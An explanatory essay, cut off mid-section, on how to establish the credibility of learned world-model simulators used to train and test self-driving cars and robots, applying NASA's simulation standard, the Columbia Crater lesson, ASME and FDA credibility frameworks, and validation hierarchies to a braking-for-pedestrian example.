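# Establishing the credibility of learned simulators that train and test safety-critical agents

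## Learned simulators and what it means to trust one

A simulator is a computer program that imitates part of the world so that people can try something without doing it for real. Aerospace, medical and automotive engineers have relied on simulators for decades, and most of those simulators consist of equations and rules written by people. A learned simulator gets its behaviour wholly or largely from data instead. Developers fit a model, usually a large neural network, to recordings of the world until it can predict what comes next. Companies that build driverless cars and robots now use learned simulators to train and test them. A simulator's credibility is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on its results for a stated decision.

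The developers train or test a policy, the rule (usually another neural network) by which a car or robot chooses its actions. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company with its own products in the field, describes the loop in which every policy works. The agent's action changes the state of the world. The agent then receives observations, such as camera images, that show only part of that state, and uses them to choose its next action.

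Suppose a self-driving car is passing a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps out between two of them, and the car must brake. The car's policy receives camera images and returns the path to follow over the next few seconds. If a developer tests this policy on a recording of a human driver who braked in the same situation, the images show the car slowing down whatever the policy does, so even a policy that would have hit the pedestrian never causes a collision in the test. Closed-loop simulation removes this problem because the policy's actions change the images it receives next. If the car brakes late, the pedestrian appears larger in the next image, and a bad enough policy ends in a collision.

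Nobody can run this test on a street with a real pedestrian. A dummy on a test track works, but every change of light, clothing or speed requires another run. Training needs far more runs than testing. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning (improving a policy by trial and error) generally takes a very large number of interactions, which are expensive in the real world and sometimes unsafe. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds.

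### Four kinds of simulator

The simulators in use differ in how much of them a person wrote and how much came out of data.

Hand-built physics engines are at one end of the range of simulators. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, artists made the streets and cars, and programmers wrote the rules by which things move. An engineer can read in the code how the car brakes. But building a simulator this way is laborious, because someone has to make every object that appears. Mei and colleagues note that physics engines approximate physical laws to keep the computation feasible, and that they do badly with anything soft or deformable.

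Reconstruction software fits a three-dimensional representation to a recorded drive, then renders the scene from new viewpoints. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, builds the scene from many small coloured blobs. The software learns the look and shape of one particular place. This works well close to the path the recording car took. Further away, the renderer has to fill in surfaces that no camera captured, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a newer kind of simulator, lists blur, ghosting, missing regions and floating geometry as the results. The same reconstruction can therefore be adequate when a car brakes in its lane for the pedestrian, and so stays near the recorded path, but poor when the car swerves and leaves that path.

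Learned models of other road users generate movement but not images, so another component has to draw the scene. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, a review by Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), describes several of these models. One, CTG++, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into plausible paths for the vehicles in a scene, and users can steer the result towards the kind of traffic they want. A similar model fitted to people on foot could generate the pedestrian's reaction to the approaching car, such as freezing, running or stepping back.

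A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what happens next from the present situation and an agent's action. Fully generative video world models make this prediction as images, and they learn nearly everything together, including how things look, how they move and how the view changes when the agent acts. Their training data are also much broader than a single drive. NVIDIA made OmniDreams by further training a general video model on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries, and OmniDreams can show weather and obstacles that nobody recorded on the street being simulated.

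That freedom is also the reason for suspicion. In an essay, World Labs separates renderers, which are meant to produce pictures that look right, from simulators proper, which are meant to produce a physically faithful state of the world, and classes interactive video models as renderers. It writes that such a model "produces what a viewer would see, not what is." For example, a generated pedestrian may look perfect but stand half a metre from where a real one would be.

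Working systems mix these kinds. In OmniDreams, for example, the learned model generates only the camera images. A conventional program called AlpaSim tracks the car's position, and separate services handle physics and traffic. Evaluating a learned simulator therefore requires first identifying which parts of it are learned.

### How a video world model generates a rollout

A rollout is one simulated episode from start to finish. In the simplest kind of world model, each step has the form

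$$s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws the next state at random from a range of possibilities, some likelier than others. A video world model has no explicit state, so past images do that job:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, a_t, c).$$

$x_{\le t}$ stands for the images so far and $c$ for anything else that guides the generation, such as a map or a sentence about the weather. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that continue a video, models that follow a given sequence of actions, and models that an agent can interact with in a closed loop. Testing the braking car calls for closed-loop interaction.

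OmniDreams is a good example because NVIDIA has described in detail how it works. A rollout begins with one image of the street, and then the following cycle repeats.

1. The policy takes the latest images and returns a planned path for the car.
2. AlpaSim commits the car to that path for the next fraction of a second and works out where the car and the other road users will be at each moment.
3. The software draws these positions as a bare diagram from the camera's viewpoint, with lines for the lanes and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian.
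4. OmniDreams starts from random noise and turns it into images in two passes. The diagram guides it, together with a text description of weather and light and a memory of the frames it generated before.
5. The new images go to the policy.

The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video, and the car's path cannot change within that interval. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7.4 metres in that time. When NVIDIA compared policies in OmniDreams, it had to slow their replanning to once every 533 milliseconds, although one of them normally replans ten times a second. A simulated car could therefore hit a pedestrian whom the same policy would have avoided on the road, because the simulator delayed its response.

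OmniDreams takes the movements of other road users as input, obtained in advance, for example from a real recording. A pedestrian on a recorded path walks on at the same pace whether the car brakes, swerves or keeps coming. AlpaSim can accept a traffic model that could make the pedestrian react, but then the test also depends on how good that model is.

Repeated generation causes a further problem because each new image depends on earlier images that the model itself made. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes another driving world model, says the central difficulty is that the policy makes decisions from generated images while the world model builds on its own past output, and both move further from anything in the recording. NVIDIA measured the decline over 20-second rollouts with a score that compares generated clips with real ones (lower is better). Under the better of two training methods,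 the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A braking test lasts only a few seconds, so it falls within the period when the score is best. But the score measures how the video looks, and it would barely change if a pedestrian were slightly out of place.

### World models in use

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. Its engineers adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to driving, and trained it to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images, since Waymo's cars use both. They can control a simulation by changing how the car drives, by changing the layout of the scene, including traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or by giving instructions in plain language. Changing how the car drives lets them ask "what if" questions, such as whether the car could safely have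 gone ahead where it yielded. Waymo's example simulations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo argues that a reconstruction breaks down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, while its fully learned model stays realistic. It published videos to support this claim, but no measurements. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the successor to Genie 3 in October.

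Robot developers use the same technique. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot data. The model takes a current image and a sequence of planned robot poses and predicts the images that follow, for four cameras at once. The team also used it to look for dangerous behaviour in scenes edited to include hazards, such as sharp objects, that would be risky to place near an untested robot.

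Some outside experts are unconvinced. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, and predicted that the practice would lead to deaths. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon asked: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo cited its safety record on real roads. Raquel Urtasun, who heads Waabi, another self-driving vehicle developer, cited a "realism score" of 99.7% from Waabi's own paired tests, which compare how a vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. Pairing is a sensible method, but the score alone is weak evidence that the simulator handles the pedestrian correctly, because a simulator could match reality almost perfectly over ordinary driving and still fail in the critical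 half second.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers in older fields use the terms verification, validation and accreditation for what a realism score alone leaves out. Verification means checking that the simulator meets its specification. For a hand-built simulator, an engineer can calculate a car's stopping distance from the braking equation and check that the program gives the same result. Validation means measuring how well the simulator matches the real world for its intended use, which is defined by the exact question it is meant to answer and the role of that answer in a decision. In the braking example, validation requires a real car and a real road. Accreditation is a responsible authority's formal decision to accept a simulator for a specific use. Accreditation for studying braking on dry roads does not extend to braking on ice.

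Verification can establish less when the simulator is learned. An engineer can still check the software around the network, for example whether it puts the boxes in the right place in the diagram. But the network learned from video how a person emerges from behind a van, and nobody wrote a specification to check that behavior against. The simulator's credibility therefore depends mostly on validation.

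Validation has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty, which are easy to confuse in a system that generates its worlds from random noise. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. Some pedestrians step out quickly and some slowly, and no amount of study will reveal which kind the car will meet next. Epistemic uncertainty is the developers' lack of knowledge about something that has a definite answer. For example, they may not know whether generated pedestrians become visible at the same moment as real ones.

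Suppose a developer runs the braking test a thousand times with different random noise and gets a smooth spread of outcomes. The spread shows how much the model's simulated worlds vary, but all thousand runs may share the same error if the training videos contained very few people stepping out close to a moving car. Such footage is probably rare, because drivers and pedestrians both try to avoid that situation. Another thousand runs would make the estimate of the average more precise without correcting the error.

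### Training, ranking and claims of safety

Developers use world models for three purposes, each of which needs different evidence. Credibility standards base the amount of evidence required on the harm a wrong answer could do.

When a simulator is used for training, the evidence for its credibility can be fairly light, provided that somebody tests the finished policy elsewhere before relying on it. The main danger is a policy that learns to exploit the simulator's errors. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a driving world model used for both training and testing. Its evidence for the trained policies is that the company's own road testers noticed qualitative improvements, which is weak support but does come from real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions in simulated tests after training in a world model. The test scenes were separate from the training scenes,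 which rules out plain memorisation, but the policy may still have improved only at driving in simulators.

A simulator used only to rank policies can get every score wrong as long as it gets the order right. The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight versions of a robot policy in its Veo simulator and on real robots, across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator's predicted success rates were too low, but it ranked the versions accurately, so the error hardly matters for choosing between them.

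NVIDIA also found that OmniDreams ranked four driving policies in the same order as a reconstruction-based simulator did, over 501 scenes. The comparison was not with real driving, but the reconstruction is built from real recordings, so the check is not wholly circular in the way Cummings fears. NVIDIA counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of the recorded path, which is reasonable because that is where a reconstruction can be trusted. Still, the policies were easy to rank, because three of the four were the same model with four, two or one of its cameras switched on.

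A claim that a policy is safe requires the scores themselves to be accurate, especially for rare and dangerous events. Suppose the world model renders pedestrians slightly too sharply against the dark side of a van. Every policy then detects them slightly early and brakes in time more often than it would on the street. The best policy probably still ranks first, and training may suffer little, but the claim that the car stops in time is false, and someone who relies on it may put a car on the road that hits people.

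Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds a reason why good prediction is not enough to trust a simulator. A model fitted to data can learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions. But a safety argument has to establish what happens to a particular car when visibility gets worse, and the correlations in the data may give the wrong answer about that causal effect.

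Waymo's 2026 recalls show that a world model's ability to generate a flood is not, by itself, evidence that the car can cope with one. In February the company showed its world model generating a flooded street. In May it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could fail to avoid standing water, and in June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed construction zones on fast roads. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the recalls, rightly warns against blaming the world model, because the fault may have been in how the cars recognised the hazard or weighed it against other risks.

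## How the intended use and its risk set the evidence required

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used a simulation tool called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had cut into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers judged that the real damage would be less severe. On 1 February Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

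The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) prints the equation behind Crater, which gives the penetration depth $p$:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

$L$ and $d$ are the length and diameter of the projectile, $\rho_P$ is its density, and $V$ is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the tile. $V^*$ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments, so even this hand-written simulator depended partly on data.

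Engineers had checked Crater against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. They estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Nobody had fired larger pieces at the tiles, because nobody believed that debris that large could hit the shuttle. The foam's speed and density were within Crater's range, but its 6-inch diameter was three times the 2-inch limit. For a projectile of given proportions, the depth the equation predicts grows in direct proportion to diameter, and no test had shown whether that still holds for a diameter of 6 inches.

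The engineers discounted the prediction for two reasons. Crater did not account for the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the surface, and in tests with small pieces it had predicted deeper damage than occurred. The first reason is physically sensible, but overestimating damage from small pieces does not guarantee overestimating it from large ones. The board wrote, "When used outside its validated limits, Crater's precision is unknown."

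The fatal damage was to the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. For these the team used a similar equation, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice. The equation predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and in one reconstruction of the foam's path, it hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that a panel would survive a foam strike at that angle. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, a compilation of the board's conclusions, impact tests showed that foam could cause damage ranging from a crack in a panel to a hole of 16 by 17 inches.

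Managers heard little of this reasoning, and the board found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions and their uncertainties to them. It also found that managers had required engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. The burden of proof matters a great deal when a simulator is used outside its tested range. If it falls on whoever raises the alarm, people can dismiss an alarming prediction simply because it is uncertain.

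Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues describe in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* how NASA then set up the Diaz Team to find lessons that applied to the whole agency. The team called for a standard for simulations, and NASA issued the first permanent version in July 2008. The standard had to cover fields from fluid dynamics to radiation, which need quite different technical checks, so its writers concentrated on what a team must record and tell the decision maker, and left the methods to specialists. The standard can apply to learned simulators mainly because of that choice.

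### The steps of NASA's standard

Under the current version of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), a team begins by writing down the simulator's intended use. The statement covers the relevant parts of the real system, the conditions in which the team means to validate the simulator, the results it should produce and the decision those results will inform. For the car and the pedestrian who steps out between parked vans, the intended use might be to estimate how often one version of the policy stops in time, in daylight on dry roads at 30 to 50 km/h, to help the company decide whether to remove the safety driver. "Testing automated driving" would be too vague. Adding rain later would be a new use, which the team would have to assess.

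The team then assesses criticality, which combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the simulation's influence on that decision. Influence is "controlling" when the simulation is the only information available, and "negligible" when there are ample tests of the real system in its real environment. Consequences go up to "catastrophic", which includes death and permanent disability. NASA's sample grid looks like this:

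| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

A simulation in a red cell is a clear candidate for applying the whole standard. In a yellow cell, project managers decide whether to apply it together with NASA's technical authority, an engineering office whose funding does not depend on the project. In a green cell, there is no pressing need to apply it. The last column, where a wrong decision could kill someone, has no green cells. There, a team can get from red to yellow only by testing the real system in its real environment. Plentiful data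 from similar systems, even with a second credible simulation, lower the simulation's influence on the decision only to "moderate", which is still red.

Next the team assesses eleven factors, which NASA illustrates with scores from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five factors concern the simulator: the origin of the data behind it, verification, validation, technical review and the management of its development. Six concern a particular set of results, including how well the proposed use fits the permitted uses, how well the team has described the uncertainty and how sensitive the results are to small changes in the inputs. A team gets no partial credit for nearly reaching a level.

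For validation, level 1 requires a sound conceptual model, which describes the processes the simulator should represent. Level 2 requires some important outputs to agree with measurements from a similar system, such as another model of car. Level 3 requires all important outputs to agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment, such as the actual car on a test track with a dummy. Level 4 requires all outputs to agree with measurements from the real system in its real operating environment, over its full range of operation. Engineers usually build this evidence through a validation hierarchy, from single components to the complete system.

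A team must validate its conceptual model to reach level 1 on NASA's scale, but a video world model does not have a conceptual model in the usual sense. Its developers can describe the network and the training data, but not the processes that the network has learned to represent. Read strictly, the rule would keep the score at 0 however well the generated scenes matched real ones. A team might reasonably offer a list of required dependencies instead. For example, braking must slow the pedestrian's apparent approach and must not change the pedestrian's clothes. The technical authority would decide whether that list is enough.

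Other factors also need reinterpreting. NASA counts all the data that goes into a model as part of the model, and the top score for data origin requires the team to trace all of it to the real system. For OmniDreams, that would include NVIDIA's driving videos and the data behind the general video model it started from. For sensitivity, the top score requires the team to know how the results respond to more than half of the variables and parameters. A large network has a vast number of parameters, none with a physical meaning of its own, so the sensible substitute is to vary things that do have one, such as the pedestrian's speed or the gap between the vans.

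NASA also requires a record of the simulator's limits. The validation domain is the range of conditions in which the simulator has agreed acceptably with measurements. A team may use the simulator outside this domain, but must then attach a warning, called a placard, that states which limit was exceeded and by how much, and assesses the effect on the results. The placard would have been easy to write for Crater, because its inputs were numbers and the foam was 400 times too large. But the input to a video world model is an image, perhaps with a sentence of text, and there is no agreed way to measure how much further a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk is from the tested conditions than one in a light coat at noon. The team can set limits on quantities it thinks of, such as speed, distance and brightness, but the model may be sensitive to something it did not think of.

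Finally, the decision maker gets a report that must contain the best estimate, a statement of its uncertainty, the assessments of all eleven factors, warnings about any limits exceeded and the risks of relying on the result. If the team has no estimate of uncertainty, it must say so clearly. The report must also give the analysts' qualifications, and NASA recommends including dissenting opinions. Much of this responds directly to the Columbia accident, in which the engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it to assess the foam strike.

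### NASA's advice on AI models

A handbook that NASA (2026) approved in February explains how to apply the standard to models built with machine learning. It covers surrogates, which are models fitted to data to approximate the outputs of a slower simulation or a real system. A machine-learned surrogate that supports a critical decision is subject to the same credibility and risk assessments as any other model. The validation data must be independent of the training data.

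That independence is especially important for a learned simulator. The standard defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with reference data, and by this definition all of a world model's training is calibration. Low error on the training videos is therefore not evidence of validity, no matter how many hours of video there are.

The handbook treats the choice and preparation of data as perhaps the most significant part of the evidence. It recommends showing, where applicable, that:

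- there are enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence that the application needs;
- the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones;
- the team has looked for coincidental patterns in the data;
- the data are not so clean that the model cannot cope with noisy inputs.

Abnormal conditions are the hard part of the pedestrian example, because footage of them is probably scarce. The model may also learn coincidental patterns. If most pedestrians in the videos who emerged from between vans did so near a crossing, the model may generate such pedestrians late, or not at all, on a street without a crossing. The requirement for enough data to fit every parameter suits a small statistical model, but developers of very large networks cannot meet it literally, because many different parameter settings can fit the same data about equally well. Performance on independent test data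 is a better guide for such networks.

Outside developers, such as a robot company that fine-tunes someone else's video generator, may be unable to supply much of this evidence. NASA notes that even "open" AI models often come with their parameters but without their training data, which may make evaluation difficult or impossible.

According to NASA's handbook, the standard may apply less to AI that does not predict how the real system will respond, such as chatbots, note-taking software and systems that generate images, video or sound. The better reading is that this depends on what the AI is used for, not on what it generates. A video world model that predicts what a car will see after it brakes is predicting the response of a real system. The same network could therefore fall under the standard when someone uses it to test a car, but not when someone uses it to illustrate a presentation.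 NASA could have made this plainer, since the handbook elsewhere describes generative AI tools as outside its scope.

### How medicine adjusts rigour to risk

Engineers who simulate medical devices use a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) called VVUQ 40, which the society first issued in 2018 as V&V 40. It borrows several ideas from NASA's standard. A team states the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, which is the medical term for intended use. It then assesses model risk, which in shorthand is

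$$\text{model risk} = \text{model influence} \times \text{decision consequence}.$$

In practice, teams usually rank both quantities as low, medium or high and combine them in a grid instead of multiplying them. ASME adds a direct link from that risk to the rigour of each check. Its standard lists 13 credibility factors, such as the number of samples in the validation tests, and the team chooses a level of rigour for each and justifies it by the risk. Testing one heart valve may be enough for a low-risk question, while a high-risk question may require enough valves for a statistical comparison.

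The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this logic in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance sorts credibility evidence into eight categories and separates agreement with calibration data from validation against independent data. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms but excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a patient simulator learned entirely from hospital records.

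Two years later the agency applied part of the same logic to AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft on AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes drug discovery and office uses of AI that do not affect patients or study results. Its seven steps are to define the question, define the context of use, assess the model's risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate. The FDA notes that ASME wrote its standard for physics-based models, and takes from it only the high-level ideas behind the first three steps. The method of deciding how much evidence a model needs therefore carried over to AI fairly easily, but the FDA had to describe different technical checks, with more attention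 to training data.

The document still appears to be a draft. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, called it a draft in February, and the government's guidance portal lists it as one in its FDA entry. In July, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that high-level turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. Even a final version would contain only recommendations.

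### The diabetes simulator

The FDA's best-known decision to let a simulator replace physical tests predates these documents and involved an agent acting in a closed loop. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little leaves their blood sugar too high, and too much can lower it enough to cause seizures or death. In the 2000s, researchers were developing controllers that read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump. They normally had to test such a controller on animals before trying it on people.

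*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator that researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built to replace animal trials of insulin controllers. It combines equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body with models of sensor errors and insulin pumps. Its 300 virtual patients are divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for the animal trials, though trials on people remained necessary.

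The developers based the equations on a study that used chemical tracers to follow glucose through the bodies of 204 volunteers without diabetes after a meal. They then adapted the parameters to type 1 diabetes. They checked that the virtual patients varied about as much as real ones, for example in how far a unit of insulin lowers their blood sugar, and that simulated glucose levels resembled those recorded in clinical studies.

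This was good evidence for using the simulator in place of animal trials, but not for selling a controller to the public. The simulator only had to be at least as informative as those trials, and a handful of animals is a weak guide to how blood sugar varies among people. A bad controller that passed in simulation would next have been tested in a small trial under medical supervision, where staff could step in. In ASME's terms, the possible harm was serious, but the human trials limited the simulator's influence on any decision about wider use.

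In the first trials, reported in *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010), 20 adults used a controller designed entirely in simulation, and episodes of low blood sugar at night fell from 23 to 5. This is encouraging, but 20 people are too few to reveal rare failures. The simulator also had a weakness in how its virtual patients responded to low blood sugar, when a controller's mistakes are most dangerous. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes a new version that changed this response.

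A learned simulator could likewise replace one stage of testing and still be followed by a supervised real-world stage, but its developers would have a harder case to make. A car company could not inspect and debate a video world model equation by equation, as physiologists could with the diabetes simulator, so it would need more comparisons with reality to reach the same confidence.

### Three decisions about the braking car

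NASA's grid shows how the same world model can need very different evidence depending on its intended use and risk. The grid does not bind car companies, whose industry has its own rules for virtual testing, including vehicle regulations and the specification ISO/PAS 34506.

Suppose a company trains its policy in the world model and must next decide whether to try it on a test track. It bases this decision mainly on results from other tests, and a mistake would waste a few days of track time. The simulation's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both minor, so the cell is green. If the company is instead deciding whether to put the policy on public streets, the consequence becomes catastrophic, and the cell is yellow even if the simulation's influence is negligible. The influence stays that low only if the real tests include people stepping out from behind obstacles. If the company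 tests for this danger only in the world model where it trained the policy, the cell is red again.

Suppose the company has four versions of the policy, has time to test only one on the track, and chooses it by the scores in the world model. The influence is controlling, since the company has nothing else to go on. The consequence is minor, since picking the wrong version wastes a few weeks, so the cell is yellow. Only the order of the scores has to be right for this use, but a ranking can turn into a safety claim without anyone noticing. If version A is already driving on public streets and the company releases version B because it scored higher, people's lives depend on the ranking, and version B might be better on average but worse with pedestrians.

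The consequence of removing the safety driver is catastrophic from the start. A company with no real tests of this situation is in the top right-hand cell of the grid. Tests on a track with a dummy help, but they count at best as tests of a similar system in a similar environment, so the cell is still red. To reach yellow, the company needs results from real streets with real pedestrians. It cannot stage these encounters, so it has to wait for them to happen in ordinary driving with a safety driver on board. The company most wants a simulator for situations too rare or dangerous to test, but the same rarity or danger keeps it from getting the real evidence that would make it less dependent on the simulator.

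### Scores and errors

Critics object that scores from 0 to 4 mostly measure how carefully people worked and put no bound on the simulator's error. A team could document everything, pass an independent review, earn high scores for both, and still have a world model that places pedestrians half a metre from their correct positions. The scores are also only ordinal, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, and an average of several scores has no clear meaning.

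The designers of such scales largely agree. NASA says teams should not combine the scores for different factors, and it sets no minimum for any of them. Each project chooses its own thresholds based on criticality. Sandia National Laboratories has a similar scale, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano introduced in 2007. It grades six elements of a simulation effort on four levels, and they state that it does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application. It also fits learned simulators badly because they wrote it for programs that solve physical equations. Elements such as physics model fidelity have no clear counterpart in a network that learned from video.

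The validation score reflects more than diligence because it involves a comparison with reality, but NASA's minimum condition for agreement is weak. It requires only that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurements overlap. Suppose the simulated car stops in 12 metres on average, give or take 2, and the real car in 14.5 metres, give or take 1. The ranges overlap between 13.5 and 14 metres, which meets the minimum. But a pedestrian who steps out 13 metres ahead is safe in the average simulated run and gets hit in the average real one. The condition is also easier to meet when a team is less sure of its simulator, because the simulation's uncertainty range is wider.

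A project can set a stricter condition, for example that the simulated stopping distance must never be more than half a metre shorter than the measured one. NASA requires projects to record their acceptance criteria, which can include a limit on error like this one. A claim of safety needs such a limit, and the team must also show that the limit holds in conditions the team has not tested, which no score can show.

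The scores are more useful for stopping a bad decision than for justifying a good one. On the 2024 scale, using Crater to assess Columbia's foam strike could hardly have earned more than a 1 for fit with earlier uses. Managers could not have learned from that score how deep the damage was, but they would have seen that no relevant tests supported the reassuring judgement. That was a good reason to obtain the photographs of the wing that the engineers were asking for.

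## Testing a simulator from its components up to the whole system

A limit on a simulator's error is useful only if engineers can measure the error and trace it to its cause. A simulated car may stop in the wrong place because the code has a bug or because the equations for tyre grip are inaccurate, and these faults need different fixes. Engineers therefore check the code before comparing its results with reality, and they test the components before the whole system.

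### Checking the code and the calculation

Code verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes, slowing by 5 metres per second every second. Its exact stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or 10 metres. A simple program moves the car forward in short time steps and keeps its speed constant within each step. With steps of 0.1 seconds it gives a stopping distance of 10.5 metres, and with steps of 0.05 seconds it gives 10.25 metres. In theory, halving the step should halve this method's error, as it does here. If the error had stayed at half a metre, that would suggest a bug.

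Most equations worth simulating have no exact solution to compare with, so engineers use the method of manufactured solutions. They choose a formula for the answer, such as a smooth curve for the car's position, and calculate the extra force that would make it an exact solution. They then add that force to the program and check that it reproduces the curve, which need not be realistic. Knupp and Salari tested the method on 21 coding mistakes, and it exposed every one that kept a program from solving its equations correctly.

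Solution verification estimates the numerical error of a particular run whose exact answer is unknown. The two braking runs give a rough estimate. If halving the step halves the error, the 0.25 metres between the two results equals the error remaining in the finer run, and the true answer should be near 10 metres. Engineers usually multiply such an estimate by a safety factor, because abrupt events such as a wheel locking can prevent the error from shrinking in proportion to the step.

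Neither check compares the program with the real world. A program can solve its equations perfectly and still use dry-road friction for a wet road. Some hand-built simulators also fail these checks. Hatton examined more than 100 scientific programs over seven years and concluded that people should treat the results of many software packages with as much disbelief as an unconfirmed experiment. Learned simulators should be compared with the actual record of physics programs, which often fall short of the ideal.

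### The validation hierarchy

Next, engineers compare the simulator with measurements. William Oberkampf, who helped develop Sandia's maturity scale, and several colleagues recommended making these comparisons in tiers of increasing complexity. The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, a NASA-hosted tutorial on flow simulation, illustrates the tiers with the air inlet of an aircraft engine. The last column applies them to the braking car.

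| Tier | Contents | Aircraft inlet | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit problem | One physical effect, simple shape | Air flowing over a flat plate | One tyre on a test rig |
| Benchmark case | Two effects, usually interacting | A shock wave meeting the slow air near a wall | A tyre and a brake on the same rig |
| Subsystem | One part of the system, perhaps simplified | The inlet's diffuser | The whole car braking on command on an empty track |
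| Complete system | Real hardware, all effects together | The inlet in a large wind tunnel | The car with its cameras and policy, facing a dummy |

Measurements become less complete and less certain as tests move from components to the whole system. Researchers can measure nearly everything about air flowing over a flat plate. In a test of the complete inlet, they mainly want to know whether it works, and they may be quite unsure of the exact conditions under which the air entered. A simulator cannot reproduce a test without a record of its starting conditions.

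Unlike an ordinary test, a validation experiment should measure every input the simulation needs and withhold the outcome from the modellers until they have made their prediction, as Roy and Oberkampf (2012) advise in *Validation*. Such a blind comparison is harder to arrange for a world model, because its developers would have to keep the test recordings out of both their own training data and the data used to train any general video model they started from.

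No team can run every experiment, so Shaw, Luckring and colleagues, in *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation*, describe how to choose among them. Experts rate how strongly each element of the hierarchy affects the quantity of interest, and once they rate an element as unimportant, they can skip everything below it. For the remaining elements, they record whether the existing evidence is adequate, inadequate or unknown. For a car stopping from 50 km/h, they would rule out air resistance early but keep the visibility of a pedestrian at dusk.

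The lower tiers need testing even though people care about the complete system, because errors in the components can cancel and make the complete system look accurate. Suppose the simulated images are slightly murky, so the policy starts braking 0.1 seconds later than it would on the road. At 50 km/h, this adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. Suppose also that the simulated tyres grip too well, which takes 1.4 metres off the braking distance. The total stopping distance is then correct, and a team that tests only the complete system at 50 km/h will find neither error.

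However, the distance lost to the delay grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 70 km/h, the delay adds 1.9 metres to the stopping distance and the tyre error removes 2.7, so the simulated car stops 0.8 metres too soon. Testing the tyre model on its own would have revealed this error at either speed.

### Putting a number on the error

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), now called VVUQ 20, sets out a procedure for comparing one simulated quantity with one measurement. The comparison error is the simulated value minus the measured one:

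$$E = S - D.$$

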